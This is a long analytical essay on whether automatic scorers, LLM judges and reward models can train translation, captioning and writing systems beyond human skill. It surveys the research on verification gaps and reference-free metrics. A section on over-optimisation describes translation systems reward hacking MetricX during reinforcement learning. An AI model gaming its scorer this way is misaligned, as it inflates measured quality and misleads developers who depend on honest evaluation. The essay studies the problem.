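# Can a scorer train superhuman translation, captioning or writing without already having the skill?

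## What is the circularity, and which tasks does it affect?

An AI system can learn to translate, caption images or write prose by imitating human examples. It can also learn from ratings. The system produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. Imitation offers no obvious way to surpass the people being imitated, but ratings might, since a scorer can prefer an output that no human would have written. These tasks have no answer key, however, so the scorer needs some grasp of what a good translation, caption or story is. A circularity would arise if a scorer reliable enough to train a skill must already have that skill. In that case, training a translator better than every human would first require a judge better than every human.

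### Training against a scorer

The generator is the system being trained, and the scorer is whatever assigns a quality score to its outputs. Given an input, such as a sentence to translate, the generator samples several outputs, which differ because sampling involves chance, and the scorer gives each one a number. The simplest way to use these scores is best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs. A developer can show that output to a user, or collect many such outputs and train the generator to imitate them. Reinforcement learning also uses the low scores. It adjusts the generator to make outputs with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely, then samples from the updated generator and repeats.

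Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the usual training target as an expected score minus a penalty:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − λ · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here x is the input, y is an output and r is the score. π is the generator's probability distribution over outputs, and π_ref is that distribution before reinforcement learning began. KL measures how much the two differ, and λ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The formula does not include true quality, which developers hope to raise by raising r.

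The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how Google researchers used both methods to train a family of open translation models. They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produce 128 candidate translations of each source text, kept the best according to an automatic quality metric called MetricX, and trained on those along with human translations. They then used reinforcement learning against five scorers at once. One scorer was TranslateGemma's own starting model, prompted to flag phrases that no native speaker would use. Professional translators then marked errors in ten language pairs. The largest model beat its predecessor on seven, roughly tied on two and lost on one. Its error score for English to Marathi was 3.1, down from 4.7, but for Japanese to English it was 13.4, up from 11.6, mostly because of mistranslated names. These results show that training against imperfect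 scorers can improve a translator. But the comparison was with an earlier model, so it doesn't show whether the same method could make a system better than expert translators.

### Where a rule settles the score, and where none does

In chess, the score comes from a rule that defines checkmate, so an arbiter can see who has won without knowing how to win. AlphaZero, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and according to *Learning to Play* (2026) it became stronger than the other programs in all three. No scientist had found workable rules of thumb for judging a Go position, so that judgement had to come from games. In the chess games published with *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero beat the conventional engine Stockfish while examining about 80,000 positions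 a second to Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage cannot have come from looking at more positions. AlphaZero's sense of a good position became better than anything a human could have taught it, because it could correct that sense using the result of every finished game.

Formal proof is similar. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and it can verify a proof it could not have found.

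The Last Translation Benchmark (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects inputs that leading translation systems get wrong. In one, a Greek writer describes a power cut, a missed deadline and furious clients, and ends with an idiom that literally means "go cry, Charalambos" and expresses disaster. One system translated it as "Cry me a river" and another as "It's all over, Charalampos"; the human contributor wrote "It was a complete disaster." A judge who knows no Greek might well like "Cry me a river" because it is fluent, idiomatic and sounds right after a bad day, but it adds a mocking tone that the original lacks. The human version is only one good answer, since a blunter one would suit a different speaker.

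Captions have the same problem. *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation*, by Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues, shows several valid captions of one image that share no content words. One would suit Lego's Instagram account and another a travel guide, so nobody can name the best caption without knowing what it is for. A story opening is even less constrained. A translator has a source text and a captioner has an image, but a writer asked to begin a ghost story may start with the house or with a quarrel over the rent. Which opening is better depends partly on pages not yet written.

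Translation, captioning and writing are open-ended tasks, in which many outputs are acceptable and no mechanical test picks out the best. But some parts of these tasks have right and wrong answers. A program can count the characters in a subtitle, and a caption that mentions three dogs is wrong if the image shows two. The circularity is a risk for the aspects of quality that such checks don't cover.

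### The kinds of scorer

Five kinds of scorer recur in the research on these tasks.

- Word-overlap metrics compare an output with a reference answer, usually one that a human wrote. BLEU counts the short word sequences that the two share. CIDEr, designed for captions, gives less weight to sequences that turn up everywhere.
- Learned metrics are neural networks. COMET predicts the rating a human would give a translation; CLIPScore places image and caption in a common mathematical space and measures how close they lie. CLIPScore is reference-free, meaning that it sees only the input and the output.
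- Reward models are models that developers train to predict which of two outputs people prefer, and then use as the score in training.
- LLM judges are large language models that grade outputs, on the strength of a prompt or of further training.
- Human raters score outputs directly, and their ratings also supply the training data for many of the automatic scorers.

*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) traces how the distinction between metrics and reward models has mostly disappeared. In the mid-2010s, researchers began to train translation and captioning systems directly against word-overlap metrics, and the systems learned to write disfluent text that scored well. Metrics that compare meaning reduced the problem, and researchers came to routinely check new metrics against human ratings and then reuse them as training signals. Reward models came from separate work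 on games and robots and reached text summarisation in 2020. Papers in the two fields rarely cite each other, but metrics and reward models both take in a generated text and return a number for its quality.

Scorers' competence varies in ways their labels do not predict. On hard pairs of English-to-Chinese translations, Gehrmann found that a small translation metric from 2022 picked the better one 86 per cent of the time, against 80 per cent for the far larger GPT-4o. On translations into English, the same metric trailed GPT-4o by 12 to 18 points. Popularity does not track quality either. Berger and colleagues counted 71 automatic captioning metrics across 314 papers and found that the five most commonly used agree only weakly with human ratings.

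### The argument, premise by premise

The worry about superhuman training can be set out as an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

1. Training reaches only what the scorer can tell apart.
2. To carry a generator past experts, the scorer must correctly rank outputs that lie above expert level.
3. Ranking such outputs takes expert-level skill or more.
4. Therefore the scorer must already have the skill that the training is meant to produce.

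Premise 1 has mathematical support. Razin and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning becomes very slow if a scorer gives nearly equal scores to the outputs a generator is likely to produce. Their lower bound on the time needed for a fixed gain grows as the variance of the scores raised to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance multiplies the bound by ten. The proof idealises training by assuming exact gradients and tiny steps, but experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters support the result. Razin and colleagues also show that a scorer that ranks every pair correctly but with tiny gaps between scores can train a generator more slowly than a much less accurate scorer with wide gaps.

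That second result temporarily eases the circularity, because training needs only a scorer that can separate good from bad among the outputs the generator currently produces, not a scoring oracle that is always right about everything. As the generator improves, the scorer has to separate better outputs, and premise 2 then applies. Anyone who hopes that a generator will generalize from well-scored easy cases to hard cases, where the scorer is unreliable, is denying premise 1.

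Premise 2 depends on what "expert level" means, because the quality of expert work varies widely. In *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations*, Zouhar, Kloudová and colleagues (2023) started with three agency translations of each of 130 English news texts. Two translation scholars, working slowly and arguing over each choice, often found all three inadequate and wrote their own, and a separate evaluation confirmed a significant gain in quality. A system that matched such careful work every time would beat most professionals on most days, and its scorer would never need to rank anything better than the best existing human work. Consistency is therefore a reply to premise 2 if the goal is a superhuman average, but not if the goal is translations better than any human has made.

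Most remedies target premise 3. Training on human preferences assumes that people can recognise a better translation or story than they could write. Reference answers let the scorer compare an output with an expert's work, but they help little in ranking outputs that are better than the reference, so premise 2 applies again. Self-critique relies on a model detecting problems on rereading that it missed while writing. Checkable sub-questions split one hard judgement into several narrow ones, in the hope that each needs less skill than the whole.

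*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) presents a very strong form of premise 3. It argues that when a language model judges a language model's output, the justification is circular by construction, and that neither a better model nor better calibration can remove the circle. This claim fits a judge that has nothing the generator lacked, but it is too strong for LLM judges in general, because a judge given a dictionary entry or a reference translation has outside evidence. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) is more guarded. It acknowledges the reply that comparison is easier than generation, but maintains that a model's performance on a task may still affect how well its verdicts capture quality on that task. This version seems more defensible, and it makes premise 3 something that can be measured.

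### Where the worry comes from

Zouhar and colleagues write in the Last Translation Benchmark paper (September 2026) that expert evaluation of a translation often takes the same ability as producing one at that level. A language model that judges other language models may therefore miss an error "for the same reason that it is a failure case". Their example is an English sentence about two new nurses who share the men's 100-metre world record. Leading systems translate "nurses" with a feminine Czech noun. A system that failed to work out from the context that the nurses are men can fail again when it grades the translation.

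For its claim about expertise, the paper cites *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018), which re-examined Microsoft researchers' claim that their system had reached human parity on Chinese-to-English news. Two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers ranked a human translation, Microsoft's output and Google Translate's. On text originally written in Chinese, the professionals placed the human translation well above Microsoft's (2.25 against 1.20 on a scale derived from the rankings). The non-professionals saw a smaller gap (1.32 against 0.94), which was not statistically significant. The professionals also agreed with one another more often, with a kappa of 0.254 against 0.130 for the non-professionals (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

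This is good evidence that expertise helps a judge, but weaker evidence for premise 3 than the citation suggests. Toral and colleagues acknowledge that they had only five evaluators and one language direction. They compared evaluators by training and profession, so the result cannot show that a judge must be able to translate as well as the text being judged. The professionals rated the machine output below the human translation, so the experiment hardly tested the judging of translations above expert level, which is what the argument is about. The professionals also agreed little about which of three translations was better (kappa = 0.254), which suggests that skill at translating does not guarantee a reliable score.

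### Breaking the circularity, or only relocating it

A remedy breaks the circularity if it gives the scorer reliable information about quality that the generator lacks, without anyone already having the target skill. It relocates the circularity if it requires the skill from someone or something else, whose limits then limit the result. The two can be hard to tell apart, as the nurse example shows. A judge that would have missed the error can catch it if told to check that the Czech word is not feminine, but a person who knew both languages had to notice the potential error and write that instruction.

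Three working tests, applied to every remedy, help to tell whether it breaks the circularity or only moves it elsewhere. The tests are not an established standard.

In chess, the scorer's extra information comes from the rules, which can be applied without playing well. In TranslateGemma, much of it came from people. One of the five scorers had been trained on several years of error annotations on translations, so part of the skill came from the annotators. Making the judge more capable may not help. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports experiments in which an LLM judge guided repairs to a system's work without seeing the material the work had to comply with. On two of three collections of tasks, the repairs made the system worse, and a stronger judge did not make up for the missing material.

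To keep improving a generator, a scorer must stay accurate above the generator's present level. Chess meets this requirement because checkmate is as clear between two superhuman players as between two beginners. Translation scorers have no such guarantee, and they already need one, since *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) notes that modern systems often match or exceed human-written references. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024) found that the metrics of its day marked very good translations too low and weaker ones too high, which blurs the distinction that further training would need. Human raters face a similar problem. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) warns that as translations improve, the raters' noise and bias may hide the differences between them.

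A score that tracks quality on ordinary outputs can fail on outputs that a generator has learned to produce because they score well. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking. A chess program cannot fake a checkmate, but translation systems learn to exploit gaps in MetricX when reinforcement learning uses it as the reward. *Mending the Holes* (2026) gives examples. One partial safeguard is to measure progress with a scorer that was not used in training. TranslateGemma's largest model also improved on such a scorer, a version of COMET, from 83.1 to 84.4. However, two learned metrics can miss the same errors, and only human translators found the damage to Japanese names.

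## Is judging a translation, caption or story easier than producing one?

Premise 3 of the circularity argument is that ranking outputs above expert level takes at least expert-level skill. Everyday experience seems to refute this. People who could not write a novel can still recognize a bad one, and diners send back dishes they could not cook. If judging is generally easier than producing, a scorer can keep ranking a generator's outputs correctly as the generator improves, without already having the skill it is training.

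### The case that checking is easier

The clearest version of this idea comes from computer science. P is, roughly, the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. Filling in a very large Sudoku grid may take a lot of trial and error, but checking a completed grid takes one pass over its rows, columns and boxes. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find, though nobody has proved it.

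Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) applies the idea to AI training. His "verifier's law" is that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to perform it. He breaks verifiability into five properties, which open-ended tasks have only in part.

| Property | Translation | Captioning | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good | Largely for meaning, much less for style | For which objects are present, but not for which deserve mention | Rarely |
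| Fast to verify: a few seconds each | For a sentence, not for a book | Usually | For a paragraph, not for a plot |
| Scalable: many checks at once | Only with automatic scorers | Only with automatic scorers | Only with automatic scorers |
| Low noise: the check tracks quality closely | Even professionals often disagree | Common metrics track human ratings weakly | Weakest of the three |
| Continuous reward: solutions are easy to rank | Easy when quality varies widely, hard near the top | Depends on the caption's purpose | Depends on the reader |

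Replacing people with an automatic scorer lets a developer score and rank any set of outputs quickly and at scale, but it doesn't guarantee that the ranking is correct. By Wei's criteria, then, translation and captioning should improve fastest where they have right answers, and fiction should improve slowest. He also notes that judging is sometimes harder than producing, since fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it.

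Wei's evidence for the law is that AI has so far solved most benchmarks, and most benchmarks are easy to verify. But he adds that a benchmark without the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular. This weakens the evidence because it means researchers have mostly tested AI on tasks they already knew how to check.

He also suggests making a task more verifiable by preparing the check in advance, as an answer key does for a mathematics problem. For open-ended tasks, preparing the check can require the same skill as the task itself. Models did far better on the *Last Translation Benchmark* when they saw an item's verification rules before translating, which shows that they could meet requirements they had otherwise missed. When the researchers asked models to write the rules themselves, this was often as hard as following them, because the model had to infer the information that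 a human-written rule would have provided.

### A biased sample of problems

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people think verification is easier because they have in mind problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition. His counterexample is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a computer program will finish or run forever. Anyone can generate a program that finishes, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no method can correctly verify for every program whether it will finish. Wentworth concludes with what he calls "rather a less impressive claim", that verification is easier than generation among problems for which verification is easy.

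The programmer has the easier job because they can choose to write a program that obviously finishes, while a checker has to deal with whatever program arrives. A commenter on a later post by Wentworth, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, makes this point about generation in general, and it applies to translators. A translator who is unsure of an English idiom can avoid it, but a judge has to know whether the idiom someone else chose is right.

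In the discussion of the halting example, one commenter replied that a checker can refuse hard cases. A worker asked for a pile of sand more than six inches tall can deliver twelve inches, and a customer who receives 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller pile instead of looking for a better ruler. A developer could likewise discard every translation that gets an uncertain score. This works while the generator produces plenty of clearly good translations, but it works less well for translations better than any expert's, which might get uncertain scores because they are unfamiliar. Another commenter objected that an adversary would look for cases that seem clear but aren't. On this view, reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem.

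A more promising reply in the same exchange was that a flaw is much easier to confirm than to find. Finding a security hole in a large program is very hard, but confirming one that somebody has pointed out is usually easy. Similarly, a reader who missed a mistranslated idiom will often accept the correction after seeing a dictionary entry. Critics could therefore help a judge do better than it would alone. But they can't certify that an output is free of flaws, because, as another commenter pointed out, finding and fixing one problem after another never establishes that none remain.

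The most formal reply concerns decision problems, which are yes-or-no questions such as whether a given Sudoku grid has a solution. A commenter observed that a checker can always ignore the submitted proof and solve the problem from scratch, so for a fixed decision problem, with a free choice of what counts as a proof, checking is never harder than solving. This is correct, but the circularity remains because a checker who re-solves the problem needs the solver's skill, which is premise 3. Re-solving also works as a check only if there is one right answer. A translator who writes her own version of a sentence and then reads a different one learns only that they differ. She still has to judge whether the other version is worse, as good or better.

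LLM judges seem to solve problems themselves even when they only have to grade an answer, and to lose accuracy as a result. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 models grade one another's answers in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The judges accepted correct answers less often as problems got harder. Case studies suggested that this happens partly because a judge works out its own solution, gets it wrong, and rejects a correct answer that disagrees with it.

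In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) deliberately had each judge re-solve the task and use its own answer as a reference. The correlation between how well models answered and how well they judged rose by an average of 0.35. The stronger correlation helps developers choose a judge by its test scores, but it is a drawback for superhuman training because it ties the scorer more closely to what it could have produced itself.

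### Spotting, comparing and certifying

"Judging" covers at least three activities that need different amounts of skill: spotting a gross error, comparing two outputs, and certifying that an output is the best possible. The French sentence "Paul a encore posé un lapin à sa sœur" translates word for word as "Paul has again put down a rabbit for his sister", but it means that he again failed to turn up to meet her.

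A judge only has to find one thing wrong to spot a gross error. "Paul put down a rabbit for his sister again" is odd enough to make an English speaker who knows no French suspicious. "Paul gave his sister a rabbit again" is just as wrong but reads well. To catch it, the judge only has to know or look up what the French idiom means, and doesn't need to be able to put it into good English.

Comparing translations takes more than checking each for errors in meaning. "Paul stood his sister up again" and "Paul once more failed to keep his appointment with his sister" both get the meaning right, but the French is casual and the second version is stiff. Many people who would never have thought of "stood up" will immediately choose it, so in this case judging is easier than producing. Choosing between "Paul stood his sister up again" and "Paul left his sister waiting again" is harder. "Stood up"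 often suggests a romantic date, which is awkward with a sister, while "left waiting" could mean that Paul only came late. A judge who misses both points will still have a preference, and may be confident in it.

To certify a translation as the best, a scorer must compare it with every possible English version, including those nobody has written, so no fact about that translation alone is enough. Which version is best also depends on context, such as who is telling the story and whether the next line makes a joke about rabbits. Wentworth gives a similar example about shopping for a refrigerator. He could not write down a test that a fridge passes only if it is the best one for his own long-term values, so he places the problem outside NP. A commenter replied that the shopper hasn't defined a computational problem at all. That seems the better description of "the best translation" too, at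 least until someone specifies the reader and the purpose.

Training doesn't require a scorer to certify that a translation is the best possible, because even a superhuman translation only has to beat the best human one. Another commenter made the same point about shopping, where a buyer wants something that improves life and can accept that something better exists. The refrigerator example is therefore too hard a test of judging, and the first rabbit sentence, which a monolingual reader can judge successfully, is too easy. Premise 3 depends on whether a judge can make fine comparisons, like "stood up" against "left waiting", between two versions that are both better than the judge could write.

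### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the vague claim that verification is easier into a number. Let f be a generator, g a verifier (which may be the same model), and u(x, y) the true quality of output y for input x. The generator's average quality is

J(f) = E[ u(x, y) ], with y sampled from f.

The verifier gives each output a score û_g(x, y), and a function w turns scores into weights. The simplest choice gives weight 1 to outputs above a threshold and 0 to the rest, which amounts to throwing out what the verifier dislikes. Writing f[w(û_g)] for the generator's outputs after this reweighting, the generation–verification gap is

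gap(f, g) = J( f[w(û_g)] ) − J(f).

A positive gap means the verifier's opinions contain usable information about quality. A generator that is already right 99 per cent of the time can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap. For each prompt, it divides the improvement by the distance between the generator's average quality and the maximum.

Their results are dated, since they come from open models of 2023 and 2024, but they show that the benefit of checking varied by task. On school and competition mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing from checking their own work, while medium-sized and large ones gained when they reasoned before giving a score. With this kind of checking, the relative gap grew with the computing power used to train the model. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one percentage point at every size, even for a model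 that answered 41 per cent correctly.

A model may be unable to perform a check that is easy in principle. Checking a small Sudoku grid is far easier than solving one, yet among the Qwen-2 models, only the largest improved when its answers were filtered by its own verdicts. It solved 8.8 per cent of the puzzles without filtering, and filtering added 17 points. The 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing. Song and colleagues suspect that smaller models lacked the reasoning needed even to check a grid, and had probably seen far less Sudoku checking than mathematics checking in training.

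They also varied the generator and the verifier separately. A more capable verifier widened the gap, and a more capable generator narrowed it, because its mistakes were harder to detect.

The definition applies to a translation or a story as well as to a Sudoku, but the gap is harder to measure for a translation or a story. Computing J requires the true quality u, which answer keys provide in mathematics. For open-ended tasks, somebody has to supply u by rating outputs, so any measured gap is relative to that rater. If the outputs are better than the rater can appreciate, the rater will miss the improvement, and the experiment will have the same circularity it was meant to test.

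Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) argue in *The Future of Facts* that researchers have been using one name for several gaps between producing something and judging it. A computational gap lies between solving a Sudoku and checking the solution, a factual gap between recalling a name and recognising it, and an aesthetic gap between writing prose like Shakespeare's and admiring it.

Davidson and colleagues measured the gap between verifying and producing facts by teaching eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it, and the gap usually closed with enough further training. This is compatible with Song and colleagues' null result on trivia, because Song and colleagues filtered a model's own answers, whereas Davidson and colleagues gave models one correct and one corrupted answer to judge, which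 can be an easier test.

The finding suggests how a model might be better at judging than at writing. A model that has met an idiom only a few times could recognise the right translation without being able to produce it. But a model can also accept answers it should reject. When Davidson and colleagues retrained the models on a changed fact, the models produced only the new answer but still accepted the old one too.

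The paper doesn't measure the aesthetic gap, which matters most for style and storytelling. It cites work in which language models preferred stronger models' outputs to their own, which is evidence against premise 3. Its Shakespeare example is less convincing, since most readers know his reputation before they read him.

### Do better producers make better judges?

A model can write well without judging well, which suggests that judging is not simply the easier part of producing. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets covering dialogue, summarisation, reading comprehension and everyday reasoning. On 10 of them, at least one model beat humans at producing responses but did worse than humans at picking the right response from a list.

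GPT-4 chose the correct summary of a news article every time when the alternatives were obviously off topic, but only 19 per cent of the time when they were subtly wrong. Humans were accurate in both cases. The models tested are long out of date, and crowd workers judged the generated responses, so a model that beat humans did not necessarily beat experts. The experiment still shows that a model's success at spotting gross errors is little evidence that it can make fine comparisons.

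Newer models are still sometimes inconsistent. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports 3,951 tests of whether a model, acting as evaluator, agrees with what it generated. Gemini 3 came close to perfect agreement on several tests, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse on closely related ones. In one case, Gemini 2.5 produced an example to fit a list of attributes and then judged that it didn't fit. Such a disagreement shows that the model failed as either generator or evaluator, but not which.

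Comparisons across models seem to support premise 3. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) ranked 15 models by how good their responses were and again by how well they judged other models' responses. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 would mean identical order, was 0.97 on difficult, mostly technical requests and 0.84 on a more open-ended set.

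Two features of the design limit what this shows. GPT-4o was used to judge both which responses were good and which judgements were right, so a model could rank high on both by resembling GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues also dropped every pair on which GPT-4o's verdict changed when the two responses swapped places, which removed more than half the pairs in each set. The correlation fell considerably when they kept these pairs. Many of them were probably close calls, which are the cases premise 3 is about.

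Lin and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with 11 judges and 21 tasks. Their judges did far better on questions they could answer themselves, but most of that advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for whether the answer under review was correct. The judges tended to approve whatever they read, and the questions a judge could answer were usually ones that other models also answered correctly, so approval was usually the right verdict. On creative-writing tasks, the judges approved 23 to 36 percentage points more answers than they should have. A scorer that lenient provides little information for training, however well it writes.

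Zhou and colleagues help reconcile these findings. Skill at solving and skill at judging rose together almost in a straight line on problems of medium difficulty. The relationship flattened on hard problems, and in mathematics even the better judges levelled off at about 65 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50.

Judges also caught fewer errors when the generator was stronger. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68 per cent of the wrong mathematics answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent of those from a strong one. Weak models contradicted themselves, while strong ones carried an early mistake through a coherent argument. GPT-4o was little better than a 7-billion-parameter judge at catching the strong models' errors. All these problems had definite answers, so the result is only suggestive for translation or fiction. But a fixed scorer did become less useful as the generator improved,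 as one would expect if the circularity argument is right.

Together, the experiments support a weaker version of premise 3. Being able to produce something is neither necessary nor sufficient for judging it well. A judge needs knowledge of the particular ways the candidates differ, and that knowledge gets scarcer as the candidates get better.

### Recent measurements on translation, captions and stories

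The most encouraging results are for translation. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash as a judge of translations tailored to a particular audience. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.80 with those of native speakers across five languages, compared with a typical correlation of 0.48 between human annotators using the same rating method. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the native speakers no better on overall quality and slightly worse on how well a translation suited its audience. This suggests that judging skill doesn't simply follow general ability.

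However, the 0.48 comes from other evaluations, and a scorer can achieve a high correlation mostly by telling poor translations from decent ones. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), for example, which studied machine translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen, automatic metrics tracked translation quality significantly on only one text, whose translations varied widely in quality.

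For captions, narrow questions can expose errors that a model makes when writing freely. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an older model, LLaVA-1.5, that mentioned a wall clock that wasn't in the image, then correctly answered "No" when asked whether the image contained a clock. When the model checked its own captions of 500 photographs this way, the share that mentioned an absent object fell from 49 to 36 per cent. Checking was easier than writing here, but the errors were gross ones, and a caption that names only objects in the image can still be useless. Even strong commercial models struggled with a harder check in *GAVEL* (Gao, Hashimoto and Saito, 2026), which asked models to detect a mismatch between caption and image, explain it and point to the visual evidence. A model that the researchers trained on human annotations did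 better.

Scorers do worst on stories. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how an LLM judge and human readers scored the same human-written stories. Their rankings agreed only weakly on creativity (0.23, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect) and not at all on surprise (0.01). They agreed most on how elaborate a story was (0.31), perhaps because a reader can see detail on the page without feeling its effect.

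*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) reports a worse failure on 300 writing samples, half of them creative by human standards. A filter based on an LLM's ratings for logic and originality accepted only three samples, all of them creative, and missed the other 147 creative ones. A lower threshold might have worked better, since ratings that are too low can still rank samples in the right order, but the LLM's ratings also correlated weakly with human ratings.

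Human disagreement can't fully explain these low figures. In *HoWToBench* (2026), a test of long-form writing, human experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.67. The LLM judges also agreed with one another, at above 0.5, but those from the GLM and GPT families correlated very poorly with the experts. Averaging several LLM judges would therefore do little to correct the preferences they share.

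## What happens when a system is trained against a scorer that sees only the input and the output?

A reference-free scorer needs no human answer for comparison, so a developer can run it on any input and at any scale. It can apply only what it learned before it received the output, even though it seems like the obvious tool for training a system past the best human work, where a human answer would no longer be a good enough standard.

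### Every such scorer defines a translator

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that a reference-free translation scorer is itself a translation model. A translation model assigns a number to each possible translation y of a source text x, then searches for the y with the highest number. A reference-free scorer M also takes x and y and returns a number. It therefore defines a translator whose output is

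y*(x) = argmax over y of M(x, y)

which means the translation that M scores above all others. Nobody has to train anything for y*(x) to exist. A developer settles it by choosing the scorer, and the most that training can do afterwards is bring the generator closer to it. If y*(x) is a poor translation, perfect training produces a poor translator.

Deutsch and colleagues' main example uses Prism-src, whose score is the average log-probability that a translation model assigns to the words of a translation, given the source. The German sentence is "Doch er ist nicht krank, er hat nur einen mächtigen Kater", where *Kater* means "hangover" but can also mean "cat". The human translation, "But he is not ill, he only has quite a hangover", scored −1.6. When they searched for the highest-scoring translation, they got "But he is not sick, he has only one powerful cat", which scored −0.4. If the logarithms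 are natural, the model gave a typical word in the cat version a probability of about 67 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent in the human version.

The gap is wider in a second example, which uses the German idiom "mit Mann und Maus" ("with man and mouse") to describe footballers defending with everything they have. A human translation, which said they "threw everything they had into our defense", scored −4.8, while a word-for-word version scored −0.4. The human translation lost most where it moved furthest from the German wording, but translating an idiom well often requires moving away from the original wording.

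The pattern in those two sentences also held across data from a 2019 translation competition. For German to English, the human translations scored lower on Prism-src than all but one of the competing systems. Outputs chosen to maximise Prism-src beat every competitor on that metric, but scored about average on BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a human reference.

Prism-src is easy to maximise because it is a working translation model. COMET-QE, which its developers trained to predict human ratings, can't be maximised in the same way, so Deutsch and colleagues took candidate translations from a strong existing system, Facebook's entry in the competition, and kept the one with the highest COMET-QE score. For German to English, this reranking produced a score of 0.478 with no further training, which was 38 per cent higher than the best competitor's 0.347 and far above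 the score of the human translations. The systems date from 2019 and the metric from 2021, so these numbers are out of date as measurements of translation quality, but they still show how easily a score can be raised.

It is less clear whether the translations improved. Deutsch and colleagues used reference-based metrics instead of human ratings, because a fair comparison would have required people to re-rate every competitor's output too. These metrics can give a good translation a low score because its wording differs from the reference. The cat and the mouse are plainly wrong, but "average on BLEURT" is weaker evidence.

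They also tested whether a reference-free score amounts to a comparison with y*(x). They treated the highest-scoring output they could find as a human reference and measured how closely each competing system's translations resembled it. On average, this similarity correlated at 0.95 with the Prism-src scores and 0.92 with the COMET-QE scores. They interpret this to mean that a translation better than y*(x) will lose points for differing from it, even where the differences are improvements. If so, training against such a scorer would not produce superhuman translation.

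However, the correlations are only partial evidence of a special link between the scorer and the reference. Any decent translation, used as a reference, would separate good systems from bad ones, and so would any decent scorer, so the two would correlate anyway. Agrawal and colleagues (2021) found no sign that Prism-src ranked systems too high for resembling its own output. Deutsch and colleagues reply that the bias exists even if it did no visible harm to that ranking. It would do more harm in training, where the generator is rewarded for moving towards y*(x).

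### Does the argument prove too much?

A proof checker also scores an input and an output. It takes a theorem and a candidate proof, and returns 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise. By the same reasoning, it defines a generator that proves every provable theorem. But writing a proof checker doesn't solve mathematics, because finding a proof can be impossibly slow. Similarly, the rules of chess determine the best moves in every position, but AlphaZero still had to learn to find good ones.

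Deutsch and colleagues concede that finding y*(x), the highest-scoring output, may take a lot of computation. For a typical scorer it is infeasible. A vocabulary of 30,000 words allows about 10^89 sequences of 20 words, and a scorer like COMET-QE has to read a complete translation before scoring it. Training can therefore add a lot even though the scorer already determines the target, because it gives the generator a quick way to produce outputs that would otherwise take an impractical search to find.

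The highest-scoring proof is correct, but the highest-scoring translation under Prism-src wrongly mentions a cat. Both scorers define generators, so that equivalence alone can't explain the error. The result depends on whether the scorer is right about the outputs it scores highest, and developers have tested it least on those outputs.

Two scorers that take the same inputs can still have learned different things. Prism-src learned from ordinary translation data, as most translation systems do, so it probably shares many of their errors. COMET-QE learned from human ratings, including some of human translations. Deutsch and colleagues found that it was less prone than Prism-src to score machine translations above human ones, and they suspect that the ratings are the reason. A scorer trained on human ratings can correct a generator that never saw them. But the information in those ratings came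 from annotators, so the circularity moves to them, and how much their judgement can improve a system is a separate question.

The scoring method in *LLMs Are Not Scorers* (Cui, 2025) puts the equivalence into practice. A language model translated the source text, and a separate model scored each candidate by how similar in meaning it was to that translation. Here y*(x) needs no search, because it is the language model's own translation. No candidate can score higher than an exact copy of it, so a better translation can at best tie and will usually score lower.

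The method often ranked ordinary translations better than direct scoring, in which a model is asked for a number. With Gemma-7B on translations from Nepali, its correlation with human ratings was 0.56, against 0.33 for direct scoring. But with OpenChat3.5 on Estonian, it did much worse than direct scoring, at 0.23 against 0.54. Cui reports that with three of five models, the method beat direct scoring on all five language pairs. This holds on only one of the two correlation measures, and for one of the three models the direct scores came from a different, older model. A second experiment compared the method with established reference-free metrics, but every correlation on both sides was below 0.05, so the comparison is not very informative.

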